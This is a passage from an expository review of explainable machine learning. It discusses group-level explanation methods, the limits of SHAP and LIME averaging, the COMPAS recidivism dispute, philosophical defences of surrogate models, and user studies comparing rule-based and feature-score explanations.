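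The method repeats the search from new random centres and keeps the best result. The user gets each group's average scores and the features that distinguish its members.

Recalculating the scores matters because the altered cases that LIME and SHAP use may lie outside the group, so two models that treat a group identically can get different scores for it. To measure this effect, Meng and colleagues replaced some of a model's outputs outside each group with random ones and checked how much the group's scores changed. For a model of bicycle rentals, the recalculated scores changed by 0.50, compared with 2.5 to 3.6 for three methods that calculate all the scores beforehand.

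The groups themselves are less reliable. On a scale where 100% means identical groups and 0% means chance agreement, repeated runs on the bicycle data scored only 44%. A competing method that splits the data with a decision tree scored 100%. Two analysts could therefore run the CohEx program on the same model and describe different groups. A centre is also harder to use than a list of conditions, because assigning a new case to a group requires calculating its distance from every centre. Meng and colleagues suggest defining groups by rules in future.

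*Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) already uses explicit conditions. Its program starts with a box that contains every combination of feature values of interest. At each corner, it finds the nearest point where the model's prediction changes and identifies the features that matter most there. If the corners differ too much, it splits the box across the feature that accounts for the largest difference and repeats the process for each half. Finally, it merges neighbouring boxes with similar scores and gives each region an average set of weights.

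For a model of heart disease, one region contains people aged 29 to 44 with cholesterol between 285 and 364. The weights there are 0.26 for age, 0.68 for cholesterol and 0.06 for a heart-tracing result. For people aged 63 to 77 with lower cholesterol and certain tracing results, the weights are 0.45 for age, 0.20 for cholesterol and 0.35 for the tracing result. Anybody can look up which region a patient is in. However, a box's number of corners doubles with every feature, so a box with 20 features has over a million corners.

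With four regions, the maps averaged 86% fidelity on heart disease and 88% on diabetes across four kinds of model. Methods that show the scores of four representative patients had between 49% and 62% fidelity, but the maps needed about five times as many numbers.

Chowdhury and colleagues also compared the maps with MUSE, the two-level rule sets from Lakkaraju and colleagues, in a study with ten students. The students were 8.5% better at predicting the model's decisions with the rules, but 46% better at naming the features that mattered in a given region with the maps. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the maps are preferable for learning which features matter. However, the study took the correct answers about features from LIME, so it tested whether the students could recover LIME's account of the model, which may itself be wrong.

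Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, form the groups last. They start with several hundred local explanations, each a simple model, such as LIME's weighted sum, that can also make predictions for other cases. Many are nearly interchangeable, so the program looks for a few that can replace the rest. Let $L_{ij}$ be the error when local model $i$ predicts the original model's output for case $j$. For a chosen set $S$ of local models and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the coverage is

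$$C(S,\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\big\{j:\min_{i\in S}L_{ij}\le\varepsilon\big\}\Big|$$

which is the share of the $n$ cases that at least one chosen model predicts well enough. The program keeps adding whichever local model raises coverage the most. This greedy method always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage for a set of the same size. Other versions minimise the average error or balance the two goals. Each case then joins the local model that fits it best. In the hospital example, a local model in which the drug raises risk would fit half the patients, and adding one in which it lowers risk would cover the other half.

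In tests on twelve datasets, about five local models were often as faithful to the original model as the full set of 500. In one test, four local models were enough to describe how a classifier distinguishes particle jets produced by quarks from those produced by gluons. Their weights agreed with physical theory; for example, wide jets counted as evidence for gluons.

The method's weak point is choosing which local model to apply to a new case. Seppäläinen and colleagues use the one assigned to the most similar earlier case. They acknowledge that a group's members may be scattered, with no simple description of who belongs. On the income data, a single linear model for everybody had smaller errors on new people than even the full collection of local models. A lender would find five sets of weights much less useful than a rule if it had no clear conditions for when to use each set.

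All grouping also loses some detail. *MELODY* (Chan, Nonato and colleagues, 2020) groups cases and features at the same time, and shows the loss in a table of four cases and four features. One case has a score of 0.2 for one feature and zero for the rest. After compression, the reconstructed table gives that case 0.133 for the same feature and 0.067 for another that had scored zero.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

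Averaging reduces random errors, such as the variation in LIME's scores from run to run, but it doesn't remove errors built into the scores. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that adds features A and B when a switch is off, and C and D when it is on. The switch is off for half the cases, and the features are independent and spread evenly from −1 to 1.

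For a case with the switch off, the model doesn't use C. But in half of the orders in which SHAP reveals the features, C comes before the switch. There is then still a 50% chance that the model will use C, so C gets half its value. On average over all orders, C gets a quarter of its value and A gets three quarters. These scores correctly measure how each feature moves the expected prediction, but they are misleading for someone who wants to know which features the model used.

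If we average the sizes of the scores over all the cases with the switch off, A gets 0.375 and C gets 0.125, however many cases there are. Recalculating the scores within the group, as Meng and colleagues do, solves the problem here because the switch is off in every comparison case. A then gets 0.5 and C gets 0. This works only if the program has found the right group.

In Amoukou and Brunel's tests on this model, SHAP's top-ranked features were the relevant ones 41% of the time, and LIME's were 53% of the time. Their own method, which measures how much worse the predictions become without each feature and groups cases by the results, was right 97% of the time. On real diabetes records, grouping cases by their SHAP scores and averaging within groups was no better than using the individual scores. But Amoukou and Brunel's method can't separate cases in which a feature has equal and opposite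 effects, like the drug's, because it squares the differences. They propose adding the signed differences to fix this.

A feature can have a SHAP score of exactly zero for every recorded case even though the model depends on it. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed such a model by choosing its outputs for the unrealistic cases that SHAP also tries, so that the feature's effects cancelled out. An ExSum rule that this feature always scores zero would have a validity of 100%. They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the scores, so that the average includes the unrealistic cases. A feature with a very small average score is then safe to drop.

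Feature scores can therefore support patterns with a definite scope, and Chowdhury and colleagues' regions are as explicit as the conditions of a rule. But while we check a rule about decisions against the model's predictions, we check a pattern in the scores against more scores from the same method, so we learn only whether the method is consistent. Different methods often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work.

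Two such patterns can conflict, as they do for the ten loan applicants. With the version of SHAP that averages over applicants who share the known features, history scores between 0.68 and 0.93 for all four people with short histories and below zero for the other six, so the pattern "a short history raises the score" has no exceptions. With the short SHAP formula, history scores zero for all ten, so the pattern "history has no effect" has no exceptions either. An analyst could test either pattern on every applicant without discovering the conflict. The history rule also refers to this feature, which the model doesn't use, but the rule is true of the four denials it covers whichever attribution method the analyst prefers.

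## The COMPAS dispute: whether a summary explains the model

The history rule fits every decision it covers, even though the lender's model ignores credit history. Anyone can check this in the formula, because the lender is invented. The best-known dispute of this kind over a real score was about race, and the score's formula was secret.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe sells to American courts and prisons. One of them rates a defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. According to *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, the scores come from 137 questions that defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. Northpointe doesn't publish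 how it calculates the scores.

The scores can affect how long people spend in prison. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge saw the COMPAS scores of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge threw out a plea deal for a year in jail and imposed two years in prison. At an appeal hearing, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the scores.

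### ProPublica's two analyses

ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes two analyses of these data.

One was a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature goes with the odds of an outcome when the other features stay the same. The outcome was a medium or high score. The features were race, sex, age, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether police arrested the person again. For 6,172 defendants, the result was

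$$P(\text{medium or high})=\sigma\big(-1.526+0.477\,\text{Black}+0.269\,\text{earlier offences}+\dots\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, as in the Duke loan model. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other features.

The 45% applies to one kind of person. If every term that isn't shown is zero, the formula describes a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge and isn't arrested again. With no earlier offences, his chance of a medium or high score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black, which is 45% higher. With ten earlier offences, the chances are 76.2% and 83.8%, which is only 10% higher.

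The other analysis involved no regression. ProPublica counted the score's mistakes among 7,214 defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, but scored medium or high | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Arrested again, but scored low | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Scored medium or high, and arrested again | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

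Northpointe defended the score with figures like those in the bottom row. A medium or high score means roughly the same thing for both groups, so the company called the unequal mistakes "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores. There is some arithmetic behind this. Let $r$ be the share of a group that police arrest again, $v$ the share of its medium and high scorers who are arrested again, and $m$ the share of its reoffenders who score low. Then

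$$\text{false alarm rate}=\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

If two groups have the same $v$ and $m$, the group with the higher reoffense rate $r$ must have a higher false alarm rate. In Broward County, $r$ was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

ProPublica replied that this was true but incomplete, because a defendant who stays out of trouble cares about the chance of being wrongly labelled. COMPAS also gave medium or high scores to 59% of Black defendants, more than the 51% who were arrested again, and to 35% of white defendants, fewer than the 39% who were. In its reply, ProPublica mistakenly described the 45% as the share of Black defendants rated higher-risk whom COMPAS misclassified. That share was 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants.

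### How race can fit a model that doesn't use it

Rudin objects to the regression. Rudin points out that most models of reoffending don't use race but do use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the available data. A separate model could therefore imitate the predictions fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." That rule would misdescribe how the original model makes its predictions. Rudin thinks this may be the main flaw that criminologists found in ProPublica's work.

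Correlation is what makes this possible. If a feature is independent of everything a model uses, people with and without that feature get the same mix of predictions, apart from chance differences in small samples. A lasting pattern in a feature the model ignores must therefore come from a correlation with something the model does use. Suppose a score depends only on age and changes by $\beta$ for each year. The gap between two groups' average scores is then

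$$\bar s_1-\bar s_0=\beta\,(\bar a_1-\bar a_0)$$

where $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_0$ are the groups' average ages. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, give figures that we can put into this formula. The median age was 27 for Black defendants in Broward County and 33 for white defendants. At those ages, they estimate that the raw COMPAS score, which Northpointe converts to the scale from 1 to 10, falls by 0.056 a year. If we use the medians in place of the averages, a score based on nothing but age would still be about 0.34 higher for Black defendants.

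Including age in the regression removes this gap only if the regression handles age properly. ProPublica's published regression sorts people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). It has no straight-line term for age, although Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica wrongly assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the score. The bands leave a similar problem, because the regression treats a 27-year-old and a 33-year-old as equally old and may attribute some of the 0.34 to race.

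### Reconstructing part of a secret formula

Rudin and colleagues tried to work out how COMPAS really uses age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave the score for violent crime as a weighted sum, with age multiplied by a negative weight. Their reasoning went as follows:

1. Apart from current age and age at first arrest, every input can only raise the score.
2. The lowest score at any age therefore belongs to people with no criminal history who have just been arrested for the first time and whose other answers add nothing.
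3. On a plot of raw scores against age, the lower edge shows what age contributes by itself. If the guide's formula is right, the edge is a straight line.

The edge became less steep with age. The general score fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year from then to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The score for violent crime fell by 0.205 a year up to about 22 and by 0.025 a year after 48.

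Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, both with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error by 1.5% to 3%, so each model was almost as accurate without it. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but the test is weaker than it looks, because adding race can improve accuracy only slightly even when there is a noticeable gap between groups. In the linear model for the general score, adding race lowered the typical error from 0.572 to 0.562. A constant gap of about 0.2 points between two groups of equal size would produce that change. On the estimated age curve, being four years younger makes about the same difference.

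The test also has the same weakness as ProPublica's regression, which is that race is correlated with age and criminal history. Those two factors can stand in for race, so a model without race might do well even if the real score used it. Rudin and colleagues also had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use. One COMPAS question asks how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. A score that relied on such answers could differ between Black and white defendants of the same age and record without using race as an input.

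Only Northpointe could settle the question, and it did so only in part. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote the company as saying that the guide's description was "clearly informal" and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. They object that the description is an equation, but take the company's statement as a sign that COMPAS may transform age, as they had guessed. They also credit ProPublica for publishing its data and code, without which they couldn't have found the flaws in its analysis.

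Whatever formula Northpointe uses, COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not arrested again. Rudin and colleagues dispute whether this is unfair. They tested a rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and found that its false alarm rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, compared with 21 points for COMPAS. They suspect that criminal history and other differences between the groups account for the rest of the COMPAS gap. This will reassure people who think it acceptable to judge defendants by age, but others will object to both the rule and COMPAS.

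### "Effect" or "relationship"

ProPublica's main article says that its regression "isolated the effect of race from criminal history and recidivism". That wording suggests that a person's score would change if only their race were different. But the article also says that race isn't one of COMPAS's questions, and that outsiders can't see what is driving the disparity.

Northpointe objected that the regression was badly specified. ProPublica's journalists replied in *Technical Response to Northpointe* that they had been looking for "a possible relationship between race and receiving a high score", and that the other factors in the regression couldn't explain the gap. This is a more modest claim, and the regression supports it, provided that readers remember how roughly it measures age. Rudin's criticism applies much more to the word "effect" than to the word "relationship".

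Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works. Many methods that claim to explain a model only show how its predictions relate to features, so Rudin would call their results "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, similarly call them "summary statistics of the predictions". They think such results can still be useful, since one may show that a neural network misclassified a picture because it relied on the wrong part.

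The new name sets a sensible standard, since people expect an average to be correct but don't expect it to reveal how a calculation works. A surrogate that disagrees with the model on a tenth of cases describes those cases poorly under either name. Changing the name also may not stop people from drawing the wrong conclusion. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that a rule summary can raise people's trust in a model while omitting the features the model relies on.

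Rudin goes too far in writing that explanations "must be wrong" because a completely faithful one would be the same as the original model and could replace it. This conflates making the same predictions with doing the same calculation. Rudin's own example about race depends on the difference, because the imitation predicts well by using a feature that the original never uses.

### What a true pattern can settle

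In a hypothetical group of 200 defendants aged 25 to 45, 100 are Black and 100 are white. A court's model rates everybody under 30 as high-risk. Sixty of the Black defendants and thirty of the white defendants are under 30, so the model rates Black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white defendants in the same 25-to-45 age band.

That pattern is true, and it shows that the model burdens some groups more than others. A defence lawyer could use it to demand a justification for the age limit. The lawyer wouldn't need to show that the model uses race, because the complaint is about the model's results.

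Suppose that another model doesn't use age and rates people as high-risk if they report difficulty finding a well-paid job. If the same 90 people report this, the two models make identical decisions about all 200 defendants, so every summary of those decisions is the same for both. But the models respond differently to changes. Deleting the question about jobs affects only the second model. A 28-year-old who finds a good job gets a better rating from the second model but not from the first. Changing the race on somebody's form makes no difference to either. A defendant or a court can't learn from the pattern which of these changes would affect a rating.

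Rudin and colleagues report that a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez on the basis of a COMPAS score calculated from incorrect data. He found the error only after the decision, and he couldn't get the decision reversed because he had no way to show that the error had affected his score. He needed someone to run the formula again with the correct data. A summary of how COMPAS had scored thousands of other people wouldn't have helped him.

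### Simplified accounts as models of a model

Several philosophers and legal scholars think that a simplified account can be useful even if it doesn't reproduce the original calculation. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare surrogates and local approximations with scientific models. Newton's physics is useful to engineers because they know it fails when they need high precision at very large or very small scales. Similarly, a simple approximation can help a trained professional predict what a complex system will do and find the situations in which it breaks down.

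Mittelstadt and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse to explain what the user must know. Some properties of a scientific model are known to match the thing it represents, some are known not to match, and nobody knows whether the others do. The surrogate built on the history rule matches most of the lender's decisions. Its reliance on credit history doesn't match the lender's formula, and nobody who has only the ten records knows how well it will do on new applicants. An analyst who keeps these points separate can use the surrogate safely, but an applicant who sees only the surrogate can't separate them, and Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that approximations are reliable for people in this position.

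For those people they prefer counterfactual explanations. A program computes the changed case from the model itself, so the explanation doesn't rely on an approximation that could be wrong. Rodríguez lacked this type of answer. However, the program returns only one alternative, which may not be the one the person wanted to know about. It also has to run the model, which an outsider can't do when the score is secret.

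A bolder defence holds that simplified accounts can give real understanding because science often relies on useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract one another, but it still helps students understand why pressure rises when a gas is heated. Its omissions are also informative, because they show that attraction between molecules hardly matters under ordinary conditions. Defenders make the same case for LIME, which gives most features a weight of zero and so directs attention to the few that make a difference.

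This defence depends on the simplified account keeping something that makes a difference to the outcome. The gas law leaves out a minor influence and keeps the major ones. But a pattern that cites race when the model uses only age leaves out the only influence and replaces it with one the model doesn't use. The defence is therefore stronger for LIME and anchors, which test the model on altered cases, than for ProPublica's regression and the loan rules, which use only recorded cases.

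*SIDEs* (2024) describes a simplification that failed. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped. The simplification was bad because it distorted the answer to the question people were using the model to decide, which was who was responsible for the pollution. Being false wasn't enough to make it bad, since the gas law also contains falsehoods. By this standard, the history rule is a bad simplification for an applicant who asks what counted against them, but a harmless one for somebody who only wants to know which applicants the lender turned down. *SIDEs* concludes that the leading methods for feature importance and counterfactual explanation also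 fail as idealisations, and suggests remedies.

Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, is more optimistic about ordinary users. Páez argues that short rule lists and small decision trees can help them understand how an opaque model works overall by highlighting its most relevant features and their effects. The paper compares these rule lists and trees with the toy models of science, such as the Schelling model in the social sciences, which are extremely simple and don't closely resemble what they represent.

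Páez acknowledges an important difference from science, where a toy model and a detailed model both describe something in the world. A surrogate describes another model, which usually detects useful correlations rather than causes. A rule list may then fairly represent the correlations in the predictions but, when features are correlated with each other, fail to highlight the ones most relevant to the model. Páez and Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore disagree mainly about who should use a surrogate. Páez expects end users to benefit from a simple one, while Mittelstadt and colleagues would give it mainly to experts who know its limits.

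Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, avoid the problem by claiming less. They draw on constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory only has to be true about what people can observe. Applied to a classifier, this means that an account must reproduce every recorded prediction but makes no claim about the model's "true reasoning". The people who maintain the account must also document how they built it and revise it whenever a new prediction contradicts it. As an example, Müller and colleagues wrote a program that maintains a set of rules for a neural network and repairs them as new predictions come in.

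This standard is close to the requirement Rudin and Shaposhnik place on a single rule, but it applies to an account of the whole record. More than one account can meet it. One set of rules based on credit history and another based on card use could both match all ten of the lender's decisions, and Müller and colleagues would let the analyst choose between them on practical grounds, such as which is shorter or easier to understand.

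Both accounts may fit the lender's records for years if those records contain only real applicants. If an auditor can also submit test applications, a single one could refute the history rules. Outside researchers studying COMPAS couldn't submit test cases, so they had to argue from the scores that Northpointe's customers had already recorded.

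## Why rules are popular and how well people use them

Philosophers disagree about who benefits from a simplified account of a model, but experiments can test how well people use one. Chen and colleagues write that patterns like their rules "have been a popular form of explanation" in recent research, and they cite the anchors paper in support. That paper introduces a method but doesn't report how often people use it. Two reviews from 2025 do include counts, and in both, rules are much less common than feature scores.

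### How common rules are

*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviews 146 papers on how to present explanations to users. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 medical studies. The two reviews define their categories differently, and one paper can count in several rows.

| Type of explanation | Interface papers (146) | Healthcare studies (82) |
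|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | 32, plus 27 with Shapley values | 58 |
| Counterfactuals | 28 | 8 |
| Examples | 19 | 14 |
| Rules | 14 | 10 |

Feature scores are more common than rules, by up to four to one among the interface papers and nearly six to one in healthcare. Rules also tend to supplement other kinds of explanation. Only four of the ten healthcare studies with rules used them alone, compared with 36 of the 58 with feature scores. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), an earlier survey of experiments with users, also found that researchers had studied rules less than feature scores or examples.

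These figures describe research, and companies may have different habits. But the ten developers Okeson and colleagues interviewed all used rankings of SHAP scores in their work, so there is no obvious sign that rules are more popular outside universities.

In their 2018 survey, Guidotti and colleagues listed rules, decision trees and linear models as the few kinds of model that researchers generally recognise as easy to understand. That reputation often went untested. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Only 22% included a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those studies (about 16 papers) involved experts in the relevant field. Some of the papers without numerical tests argued that their models were interpretable by design and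 so didn't need any.

### The case for rules

One argument for rules is that they read like ordinary language, as "at least one missed payment and card use over 70%" does, but a program's raw output may not. *FIPER* (Cappuccio, Fadda and colleagues, 2024) shows an example from LORE, a program that finds rules by making artificial cases similar to the one it explains. LORE's rule for a German credit applicant has ten conditions, including "housing=own <= 0.50". This means the applicant doesn't own a home, because the data record home ownership as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

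*FIPER* argues that rules in this form take a lot of mental effort to read, and that feature scores are easier to read but contain less information. It therefore introduces a display with SHAP scores on the left and the rule's conditions on the right, in order of SHAP score. Fifteen master's students in data science compared this display with the raw text and with an existing display that draws the conditions as coloured blocks. For each of three loan applicants, they had to identify which features the rule contained, which conditions didn't matter to the prediction, and which mattered most. All three displays included a rule, so the study can't show whether rules are better than scores alone.

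Ribeiro and colleagues argue that rules are easier to apply to new cases than LIME explanations. With LIME, a reader has to add up weights and judge whether the new case is close enough to the original for the weights to hold. People may misjudge this closeness. With a rule, they only have to check whether its conditions hold. This fits the finding that students answered faster with anchors. But the advantage probably depends on having few rules to check. Two of the ten clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) said a long list of rules could be too complicated to use on the spot.

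Rules also work with almost any model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors to a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. When it labelled "play" as a noun in "I went to a play yesterday", the anchor was that the previous word was a determiner, such as "a" or "the". When it labelled "play" as a verb in "I play ball on Mondays", the anchor was that the previous word was a pronoun. They also used anchors to explain how a translation program chose among the Portuguese words for "this", which depend on the gender of the noun. Feature-score methods such as LIME and SHAP also work with nearly any model, so this flexibility isn't a reason to choose rules over scores. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues give it as a reason why feature scores are so widespread.

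The strongest argument for rules is probably that anyone with the records can check them. Most customers don't have the lender's files, so an auditor or regulator would have to check the rules for them.

### Do people prefer them?

Ribeiro and colleagues also write that users "prefer, trust and understand rules better than alternatives", and cite two early studies. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with different explanations. People understood the system better and trusted it more when told why it had done something than when told why it hadn't done something else. Because the study compared explanations that answer different questions, it provides little evidence about whether a rule is a better answer than a list of scores.

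In the other, more relevant study, *Toward Harnessing User Feedback for Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) asked email users to think aloud about a program that sorted messages into folders. The explanations were rules, keyword lists or similar messages, and people understood the rules best. But the study was small and predates LIME and SHAP.

More recent evidence on preference is mixed. The ten clinicians in *Clinicians' Voice* tended to prefer feature scores to both rules and counterfactuals, although two said this might be because they already knew the format. Those who liked rules said that knowing how the model decides made its prediction more "believable" and gave them a sense of control. This praise applies to models that are themselves made of rules. A rule that summarizes a neural network could give a doctor the same sense of control even if it doesn't describe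 how the network decides.

Moradi and Samwald's ratings favour patterns over scores. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, look for combinations of feature values that are unusually common among the cases a model assigns to one class. For a combination $A$ and a class $c$, their measure is

$$\frac{P(A\mid c)}{P(A)}$$

This ratio equals the precision of the rule "if $A$, then $c$" divided by the share of all cases that the model puts in class $c$. Among the ten loan applicants, 80% of those denied have a missed payment and high card use, compared with 40% of all applicants, so the ratio is 2. Twenty people rated the resulting explanations easier to understand than those from LIME and MUSE, the two-level rule sets from Lakkaraju and colleagues.

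Ratings like these can't show what an explanation leaves out. Moradi and Samwald's program accepts a combination only if every part of it also passes the threshold. In the earlier model that answers yes when exactly one of two features is present, each feature has a value of 1 by itself. With any threshold above 1, the program would discard both features and never find the pattern, and a reader who sees only the patterns it found couldn't tell that one was missing.

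### Predicting the model

Liking an explanation, being able to predict the model with it, and making better decisions with it are three different things. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a preregistered study of heatmaps, distinguishes prediction from decision-making. In its test of prediction, people saw an explanation and had to work out the AI's decision in 20 new cases. In a test of decision-making, people also see the AI's output, and researchers measure how much they rely on it or how well the person and the AI do together.

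Of the 82 studies in the healthcare review, 29 looked at trust, 24 at whether users understood the model's behaviour, and 23 at how well users performed their task. Only one examined whether the explanation correctly described the model's reasoning. Half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer participants.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran one of the more careful comparisons of how well explanations help people predict a model's output. They tested LIME, anchors and three other methods on film reviews and census data on incomes, and collected over 2,000 predictions from people before and after they saw explanations. They chose equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so that knowing the true answer wouldn't help, and required everyone to answer every question.

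On the income data, LIME raised the accuracy of people's predictions by about 11 percentage points. Anchors raised it by about 5, which could be due to chance. Neither had a clear effect on the film reviews. A difference between the tests can explain why these results look like the opposite of what Ribeiro and colleagues found. Students in their study could skip the cases their rules didn't cover. Anchors give no help with such cases, so a test without skipping puts them at a disadvantage. Which test is fairer depends on whether people could decline to predict in real life.

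Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate the explanations, but the ratings didn't predict which explanations helped. Asking users which explanations they like is therefore a poor substitute for testing which ones help.

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) directly compares a decision tree with a display that lists each feature's contribution to a total. It distinguishes two prediction skills. In forward simulation, a person estimates the model's output for a case, and in counterfactual simulation, the person changes one feature to get a different output.

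A single summary rule is much better suited to the forward task of predicting the model's decision than to finding a change that would reverse it. Applicant 3 in the ten-applicant example has two missed payments and high card use, so anyone who knows the payment-and-card rule can see that the model will deny the loan. But someone asked to change one feature so that the model approves might lower the card use, since that takes the applicant outside the rule. The score would still be 4, so the model would still deny the loan. Someone who has the points for each feature can subtract and see that both missed payments must be removed. The four-rule set for the whole model also gives the right answer, because it covers approvals as well as denials.

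### Making better decisions

A loan officer who can predict all of a model's decisions may still not know which ones are mistakes. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports the best test of this with rules. A system for managing diabetes gave people advice with a rule, an example from a similar situation, or no explanation. Both the rules and the examples explained why the system had recommended one option over another.

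Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but neither rules nor examples improved their decisions. Both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest this is because each explanation gave details about one decision without the reasoning behind the system as a whole.

This result is worrying for summary rules, which also leave out the model's reasoning. If a medical model wrongly recommends a high dose, a rule can accurately show that the model recommended the same for 300 similar patients. That makes the advice seem well supported, but all 300 recommendations may share the same mistake. Adding the patients' actual outcomes, as the Duke loan display does for similar borrowers, would give the doctor some way to detect it.

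Law students trusted a biased bail model after seeing Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading rules. More practice at reading rules wouldn't have helped them, because these rules matched almost all of the model's decisions.

### Fitting rules to a person's preferences

Many different rules may cover the same case without exceptions, and a program has to choose which to show. The loan programs choose by length and support. Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, let the user's preferences decide:

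1. The program collects rules that cover the case and have no exceptions in the data.
2. The user ranks a few of them, ideally between 7 and 12.
3. The program finds weights that reproduce this ranking.
4. It uses the weights to score all the rules and shows the ones with the highest scores.

The score of a rule $r$ is

$$U(r)=\sum_{j\in r}w_j+w_s\,\text{support}+w_f\,\text{confirmation}-w_c\,\frac{\text{number of conditions}}{\text{number of features}}$$

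where $w_j$ is the weight the user gives to seeing feature $j$ in a rule, and support is a share of all cases. Confirmation is the share of cases in the predicted class that satisfy the conditions, minus the share of other cases that do. Many sets of weights can usually reproduce the same ranking. The program either picks the set that separates the ranked rules most clearly or averages 10,000 sets drawn at random. Averaging recovered preferences slightly better, while the other option brought more new rules to the top.

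Greco and colleagues tested this on two sets of data about customers leaving a company and on the FICO loan applications. On the loan data, the program found an average of three or more rules that it ranked above the best one the user had seen. In a worked example about a breast tumour, it ranked 15 rules after seeing the user's order for ten of them. Its ranking put only three of the 105 possible pairs in the wrong order, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.94. (The paper reports 0.41, apparently through an error in the calculation.)

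However, the users in these tests were simulated. Each was a random set of weights in the same formula that the program fits, so the tests show that the program can recover preferences that follow that formula. Greco and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

The inferred weights can also be misleading. In the tumour example, the simulated user gave weight to support and hardly any to confirmation, but the program's inferred weights were the reverse. Greco and colleagues attribute this to a strong correlation between the two, but here they are the same measure on different scales. A rule without exceptions covers nobody in the other class, so its confirmation is its support divided by the predicted class's share of all cases. The program therefore cannot infer from a ranking of such rules for one case which of the two a person cares about.

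A rule that someone prefers isn't necessarily a better one. For applicant 1, the history rule and the payment-and-card rule have the same support and the same confirmation. The history rule has one condition out of three possible features and the other has two, so the history rule wins whenever

$$w_{\text{history}}+\tfrac13 w_c>w_{\text{payments}}+w_{\text{card}}$$

Someone who believes that lenders care about credit history will probably rank rules about history highly. The program will show the history rule even though the model ignores history, and the person will become more confident in a mistaken belief. Someone who expects missed payments to matter would see the other rule and happen to be right.

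Nauta and colleagues distinguish between coherence, which is how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe, and correctness, which is how accurately it describes the model. They warn that an explanation can look reasonable and still be wrong. Coherence was nevertheless among the properties that researchers tested most often, and fitting rules to preferred features makes it a criterion in the search for rules.

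Preferences about length or support carry less of this risk, although a strong preference for short rules would also select the history rule. Here too, it would be safer for the lender to delete the features the model doesn't use before searching for loan rules. Applicant 1 could then choose among the remaining rules without being misled about which features the model uses.
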